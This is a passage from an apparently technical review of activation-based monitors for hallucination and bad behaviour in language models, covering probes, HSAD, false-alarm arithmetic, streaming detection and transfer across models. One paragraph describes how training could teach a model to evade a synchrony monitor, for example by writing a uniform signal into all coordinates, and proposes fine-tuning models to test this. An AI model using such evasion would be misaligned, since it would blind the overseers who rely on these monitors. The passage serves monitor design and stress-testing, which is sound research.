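The labels came from BLEURT, an automatic measure of how close an answer is to a reference answer. Li, Tu and colleagues reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. According to a longer Chinese version of the paper, they trained on 70% of each dataset and tested on the other 30%.

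| Dataset | Questions | Qwen2.5 7B: HSAD | Next best | Llama 3.1 8B: HSAD | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.815 | 0.714 |
| SciQ | 1,000 | 0.947 | 0.766 | 0.855 | 0.771 |
| NQ Open | 3,610 | 0.883 | 0.657 | 0.807 | 0.627 |
| TriviaQA | 9,960 | 0.921 | 0.734 | 0.867 | 0.802 |

HSAD had the highest score every time, usually by a wide margin. The exception is TruthfulQA with Qwen, where its lead of 0.012 is smaller than the standard error of about 0.027 we would expect from 245 test questions.

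The comparison was uneven, though, because HSAD learned from thousands of labelled answers, while most of its ten competitors measure the model's uncertainty or ask it to rate itself. Three of them, EigenScore, CCS and HaloScope, use activations but don't learn from labels of this kind. The table doesn't include a linear probe trained on the same labels, so we can't tell how much of HSAD's lead comes from the frequencies and how much from the labels.

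### Does the Fourier step help?

Li, Tu and colleagues tested the Fourier step by replacing it with each coordinate's maximum value and keeping everything else the same. The version with the Fourier step did clearly better. They also found that reading the activations at the end of the answer worked best, and that performance rose with the number of layers.

But the maximum is a weak substitute because of how HSAD arranges its data. The four vectors from each layer alternate between writes and stream states, and writes are usually much smaller than the stream. Suppose a coordinate stays near 2 in the stream while the writes to it are near 0. Its series is then roughly 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, and its largest wave has a period of two samples and a size of about 64 × 2 = 128. If the writes are negligible and the coordinate keeps the same sign in every layer, no other wave can be larger than this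 two-sample wave, whose size is the sum of the 64 stream values, ignoring the sign.

For such coordinates, the amplitude of the strongest frequency measures the coordinate's average magnitude. The values alternate because of the order in which the method lists the vectors, not because of anything the model does. A coordinate that stays near −2 has the same amplitude at that frequency as one that stays near 2, but its maximum is near 0 because the writes are the largest values in its series. The maximum therefore misses every coordinate that is large and negative, and HSAD could outperform it for that reason alone, even if frequency is irrelevant.

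The longer version describes another experiment, which switched off coordinates with large frequency components. The model then failed questions it had answered before, or replied in English instead of Chinese. We should expect this if these are the coordinates with massive activations, since removing those damages a model anyway.

A fair test would train the same network on the stream averaged over all layers, which keeps the signs and needs no Fourier transform. It should also include logistic regression on the best single layer. The longer version says that logistic regression separates the frequency features less well than the neural network does, but gives no numbers.

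Later work hasn't settled the question. Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, lists HSAD with a mean AUROC of 0.670 over six models and six datasets. This figure can't come from the original paper, which covers two models and four datasets and has no score below 0.807. Khazem took it from earlier publications, says the comparison isn't like-for-like, and cites a paper whose title and first author differ from the original's.

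### How good are ordinary probes?

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of an activation vector $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

A probe that computes one dot product takes less than half a millisecond, according to *Grounding Probes* (2026). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and intent to deceive, often earlier and with less compute than classifiers that read the text.

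More complicated detectors often add little. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared logistic regression with twelve more elaborate designs on three models and three datasets. Logistic regression matched or beat all of them, with an average AUROC of 0.952. The signal was also simple, since the direction from the average correct answer to the average hallucinated one gave an AUROC of 0.834 on its own, and removing it reduced the AUROC to 0.499, which is chance.

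Synchrony measures start by removing averages, which can hide signs of a false answer. If a model's activations shift in one direction at the start of a false answer and stay there, subtracting each channel's mean and applying a band-pass filter would remove most of that shift, although the probe would still detect it. A synchrony measure could help only if hallucinations also changed how the activations fluctuate.

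Lee and colleagues used ready-made pairs of correct and false answers, which may make detection too easy. In *PARALLAX* (2026), Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detectors and found that four of six popular datasets include the correct answer in the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a baseline that only compared words scored 0.98 without using the model. Lee and colleagues ruled out answer length as a shortcut (it scored 0.51 to 0.61), but not other differences in wording.

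Results were much weaker when models wrote their own answers. On HaluBench, only the two probes trained on labels reliably beat chance, with AUROCs of up to about 0.91. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stick to the documents provided, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, which used the differences between layers much as a frequency analysis would, scored only 0.004 higher than a single-layer probe.

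Combining several layers can help a little. When Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions of probes on the five best layers, the AUROC rose by up to 0.009 over any single layer. A classifier can therefore use several layers without anyone assuming that the pattern across them is a wave.

### What the output already gives away

A detector that needs access to activations should also do better than one that only needs the output. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, asked seven models 500 trivia questions and compared linear probes with the model's confidence, based on the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. Confidence won in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. In Pythia-6.9B, it had an AUROC of 0.761 and the probe 0.660. (The paper's text puts this gap at 0.157, but the scores in its table give 0.101.)

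The way the output probabilities change along the text is also informative. *HALT* (2026) treats them as a time series, and its best model that used their order had an F1 score of 0.67 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.43 for the best model that used only summary statistics. The output probabilities may therefore contain some of the information that a synchrony metric is meant to find in the dynamics of activations.

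Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, show how to measure what activations add. They built a strong baseline from the text, its length and format, the prompt, the token probabilities, and the agreement between repeated answers. They then gave the same classifier one more input, the score of a probe on the activations, and measured the gain:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}(\text{baseline} + \text{probe}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{baseline})$$

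In one task, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had to recall the catalogue numbers of security weaknesses, and the detector had to spot invented ones. The probe worked very well alone but added at most 0.004 AUROC to the baseline. For Qwen, the invented number alone already gave an AUROC of 0.983, which left almost nothing to add. In a multiple-choice task, the probe added 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, but Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full response.

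For a synchrony metric, the baseline should include the linear probe as well:

$$\Delta_{\text{sync}} = \text{AUROC}(\text{output} + \text{probe} + \text{synchrony}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{output} + \text{probe})$$

All answers to the same prompt should go into the same set, either training or test, as Li, Ma and Wang arranged, so that the classifier can't improve its score by recognising prompts.

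The GPT-2-medium experiment would probably fail this test. It found a significant difference only between texts generated at temperatures of 1.0 and 2.5. Improbable tokens are sampled more often at high temperatures, so the average token probability should separate the two groups almost perfectly without using any activations.

### Few alarms would be right

That difference is still useful for working out how a monitor would perform. Its $t$ of 4.98, with 15 texts in each condition, corresponds to a gap of $4.98\times\sqrt{2/15} = 1.82$ standard deviations between the averages, or $d = 1.82$. Suppose that the scores of good and bad conversations follow bell curves with this gap and equal spread. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$, then

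$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right) \approx 0.90, \qquad \text{share caught at 1\% false alarms} = \Phi(d-2.33) \approx 0.31$$

Despite its AUROC of 0.90, this monitor would miss more than two thirds of bad conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is bad, 100,000 conversations include 100 bad ones, and the monitor would catch 31 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 999. Only 31 of the 1,030 alarms, or 3%, would be correct.

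The table extends this calculation to other AUROCs. The values 0.807 and 0.947 are HSAD's lowest and highest.

| AUROC | Bad conversations caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.807 | 14% | 1.3% |
| 0.90 | 31% | 3.0% |
| 0.947 | 48% | 4.6% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 7.7% |

Raising the threshold doesn't help much. With $d = 1.82$, the threshold would have to be so high for half of the alarms to be right that the monitor would catch fewer than one bad conversation in 200. The estimate of $d$ is also very uncertain because it comes from 30 texts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.7, so the monitor could catch anywhere from 9% to 63% of bad conversations.

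A monitor with so many false alarms could still be useful as a first filter. Bad conversations would be 30 times as common among those flagged as overall, and a slower, more accurate system could check about 1,000 conversations instead of 100,000. The filter would have to use very little compute, and the 69 bad conversations it missed would never reach the second check.

Real monitors can do worse than bell curves suggest. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested probes on multi-step AI agents. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 on the AgentDojo benchmark. By the formula above, it should have caught about 64% of bad cases at 5% false alarms. At the threshold the researchers had fixed in advance, it caught none of the 38 bad cases. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7 to 20.0%. AUROC depends only on how well a monitor ranks cases, so it can stay high when all the scores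 have shifted relative to the threshold.

Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If an agent takes 50 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) describes a detector that checks for hallucinations at 31 points while a model writes. It caught 66 to 88% of them, but with a false alarm rate of up to 30% over the whole answer.

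Setting a threshold also requires many harmless examples. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had only 23 on another benchmark, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 10%. Even if none of the 23 triggers an alarm, the true rate could be 12%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, we would need 299 harmless conversations with no alarms, whereas the GPT-2 experiment had 15 texts per condition.

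### Computing phases while the model writes

The usual procedure for extracting a token's phase uses later tokens, so it can't run during generation. The phases of the newest tokens in an unfinished text would keep changing as the text grew.

A one-sided method solves this. For each channel $x$, we could multiply the last 20 values by a wave of 0.1 cycles per token and average them:

$$z(t) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{s=0}^{19} x(t-s)\,e^{-2\pi i\cdot 0.1\,(t-s)}$$

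The angle of $z(t)$ is the channel's phase relative to that wave. All channels have the same reference wave, so it doesn't affect the phase differences or R. The window covers two full cycles at 0.1 cycles per token, so any constant offset cancels, and $z(t)$ responds mainly to frequencies between 0.05 and 0.15. The result describes the middle of the window, so it arrives about 10 tokens late. We can't shorten the window much, because one cycle of the slowest wave in the band takes 20 tokens.

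Averaging over time causes a longer delay. This band gives about one independent phase sample for every ten tokens. By the formula for unrelated channels, $p \approx e^{-n\,\text{PLV}^2}$, a PLV of 0.5 becomes significant at the 1% level only after about 184 tokens, and a PLV of 0.3 after about 512. M has the same problem. An agent can delete a file with a 20-token command, long before either measure has enough data. R avoids this delay because it describes a single moment.

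HSAD avoids the filter delay because every layer's output for a token is available as soon as the model has processed that token. However, HSAD works best at the end of the answer, which is too late to stop the model from giving it.

Probes can be used before the model starts to answer, when confidence in the answer isn't yet available. Roy and colleagues measured their probes before the model had written any tokens and again four tokens later. The AUROC fell from 0.663 to 0.580 for Pythia-1.4B and from 0.630 to 0.601 for Qwen2.5 7B. These scores are low, and only Pythia-1.4B's drop remains significant after correcting for the number of models.

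*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained probe that scores each sentence as the model finishes it. The probe averages the activations within the sentence, giving later tokens more weight. Its AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.93 on three models. On one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from about 0.89 in the first third of the reasoning to 0.82 in the last. A synchrony measure that needs several hundred tokens would have to be considerably more accurate to make up for its delay.

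### New prompts, new models and further training

Li, Tu and colleagues trained and tested HSAD on questions from the same dataset each time, so their results don't show whether a detector trained on science questions would work on general trivia. Khazem's results with a different detector suggest it might not. That detector treats the attention in each layer as a network and measures how the network's eigenvalues are spaced. One version needs no labels, only a threshold, and has a mean AUROC of 0.71. Hallucinations scored higher than correct answers on four question-answering datasets but lower on two mathematics datasets, where the same threshold would have flagged the better solutions.

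The meaning of a synchrony score could easily reverse in the same way. A low M might come from a model stuck in a loop, or from one that is correctly writing a table with regular line breaks. Anyone proposing a synchrony monitor should state in advance whether high or low values are bad, then test that prediction on several kinds of text.

Transferring a measure between models is even harder if it depends on coordinates, because one model's coordinates have no counterparts in another. Khazem's detector doesn't have this problem. When its supervised version was moved from Llama 3 8B to five other models, its average AUROCs were above 0.82 on every dataset, while probes trained on the models themselves averaged only 0.763. A transferred probe should rarely beat one trained on its target model, so these results need checking.

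A small model update can change how often a monitor raises false alarms. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) kept probes and their thresholds fixed while the models received harmless updates. AUROC barely changed, but the false-alarm rate shifted, sometimes by more than a factor of two. Resetting the threshold with a stored set of harmless prompts fixed the problem. A synchrony monitor would need its threshold reset in the same way, using harmless texts as long as the ones it monitors, because the level of synchrony expected by chance depends on text length.

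Training that rewards a model for avoiding alarms is a greater danger. GPT-2, for example, could learn to raise a coordinate-based R by writing the same signal into all coordinates, since LayerNorm would keep that signal from affecting later computations. Subtracting the mean of the coordinates before computing R would prevent this. To find other ways a model could evade the monitor, researchers could fine-tune it to keep its synchrony score normal while it misbehaves, then check whether the monitor still works. A linear probe should get the same test, since training could also teach a model to avoid a fixed direction.

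### Causal tests of other measures from neuroscience

A monitor can be useful even if it doesn't measure a cause of bad behaviour. In Roy and colleagues' study, the probe's direction could help predict errors, but pushing activations along it at six strengths never turned a false answer into a correct one in any of the seven models. Causal evidence still counts in a metric's favour, because a signal the model needs is harder to remove by training. Researchers have collected such evidence for two other ideas from neuroscience, with very different results.

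In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues recorded the length of each attention head's output vector over 100 generated tokens. For every pair of heads, they calculated synergy, the information that two signals provide together but neither provides alone, and redundancy, the information that either signal provides alone. Synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. An untrained network didn't have this pattern, which appeared gradually as Pythia-1B trained.

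In intervention experiments, removing heads in order of synergy changed the models' output more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the most redundant heads reduced it least. In a third experiment, reinforcement learning improved a small mathematics model more when it updated only the more synergistic half of the heads than when it updated a random half.

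A synchrony measure needs tests like these. One weakness is that synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers while random heads come from all layers, so part of the damage may come from depth. Comparing them with random heads from the same layers would show how much. The synergy scores are also averages over many prompts, so they can be used to find important parts of a model but not to detect whether a particular conversation is going wrong.

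Resemblance to brain activity did much worse. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) asked people and 17 language models to continue the same eight patterns, such as AAABAAA. For each attention head, the researchers measured whether patterns that produced similar EEG responses in people also produced similar outputs from the head, and how much the head contributed to the correct answer. The correlation between these two measures averaged 0.017.

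Removing the most brain-like heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, by up to 12.8 percentage points on average. But removing the heads that contributed most to the answer reduced accuracy by up to 42.6 points more than random removal, even with half as many heads removed. Some brain-like heads focused on the odd symbol out, as people's eyes do. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing the 800 heads that did this most lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads usually lowered it to below 50%.

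A measure's success in neuroscience is therefore weak evidence that it picks out anything important in a transformer. To test this for phase-locking, researchers could rank heads by their average phase-locking value (PLV) with other heads, remove them in that order, and compare the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers.

### Where synchrony might be useful first

The most plausible use of a synchrony metric is to flag broken generation, especially loops. A ten-token loop brings M close to 0, as explained earlier. Farid suggests that understanding repetition loops better could make generation more reliable. But a simple program can find exact loops by checking whether the last 30 tokens match the 30 before them. To be useful, the metric would have to detect loops this program misses, such as a list whose numbers change while the rest of each line stays nearly the same,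 or give a warning before the repetition is visible.

Different failures may also need different measures. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) measured how concentrated a translation model's attention was. In the best layer, this measure detected translations unrelated to the source with an AUROC of 0.946. For repetitions, its AUROC did not exceed 0.667 in any layer, and in the last layer it was 0.374, which is worse than guessing.

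A second use is to check a model after compression or another change that should leave its behaviour unchanged. Engineers could run the old and new versions on the same texts and compare a synchrony measure that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, so any difference would come from the model. This avoids the problems of delay and rare events, but the engineers would need to show that the measure finds faults that don't already show up in the model's predictions.

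Synchrony might also help researchers decide which components to study. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form more than 500,000 pairs, too many to test each one by intervention on many prompts. A measure that produced a shortlist of 100 pairs would save a lot of work even if 90 were false leads, because checking each one takes only a few extra runs of the model.

*Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (Jeong, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that a synchrony monitor could borrow. The method follows the residual stream from layer to layer, but only along directions that separate the most likely next token from its closest rivals. Its features include the length of each step and how sharply the path turns, and they don't change when the axes chosen for those directions are rotated. A small trained network uses these features to detect unreliable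 answers and find the block where the path first looks abnormal. The model then goes back to the token where this happened and regenerates the rest of the answer with the step at that block limited. Each alarm therefore comes with a testable intervention, whereas a low R doesn't identify which part of the model to change.
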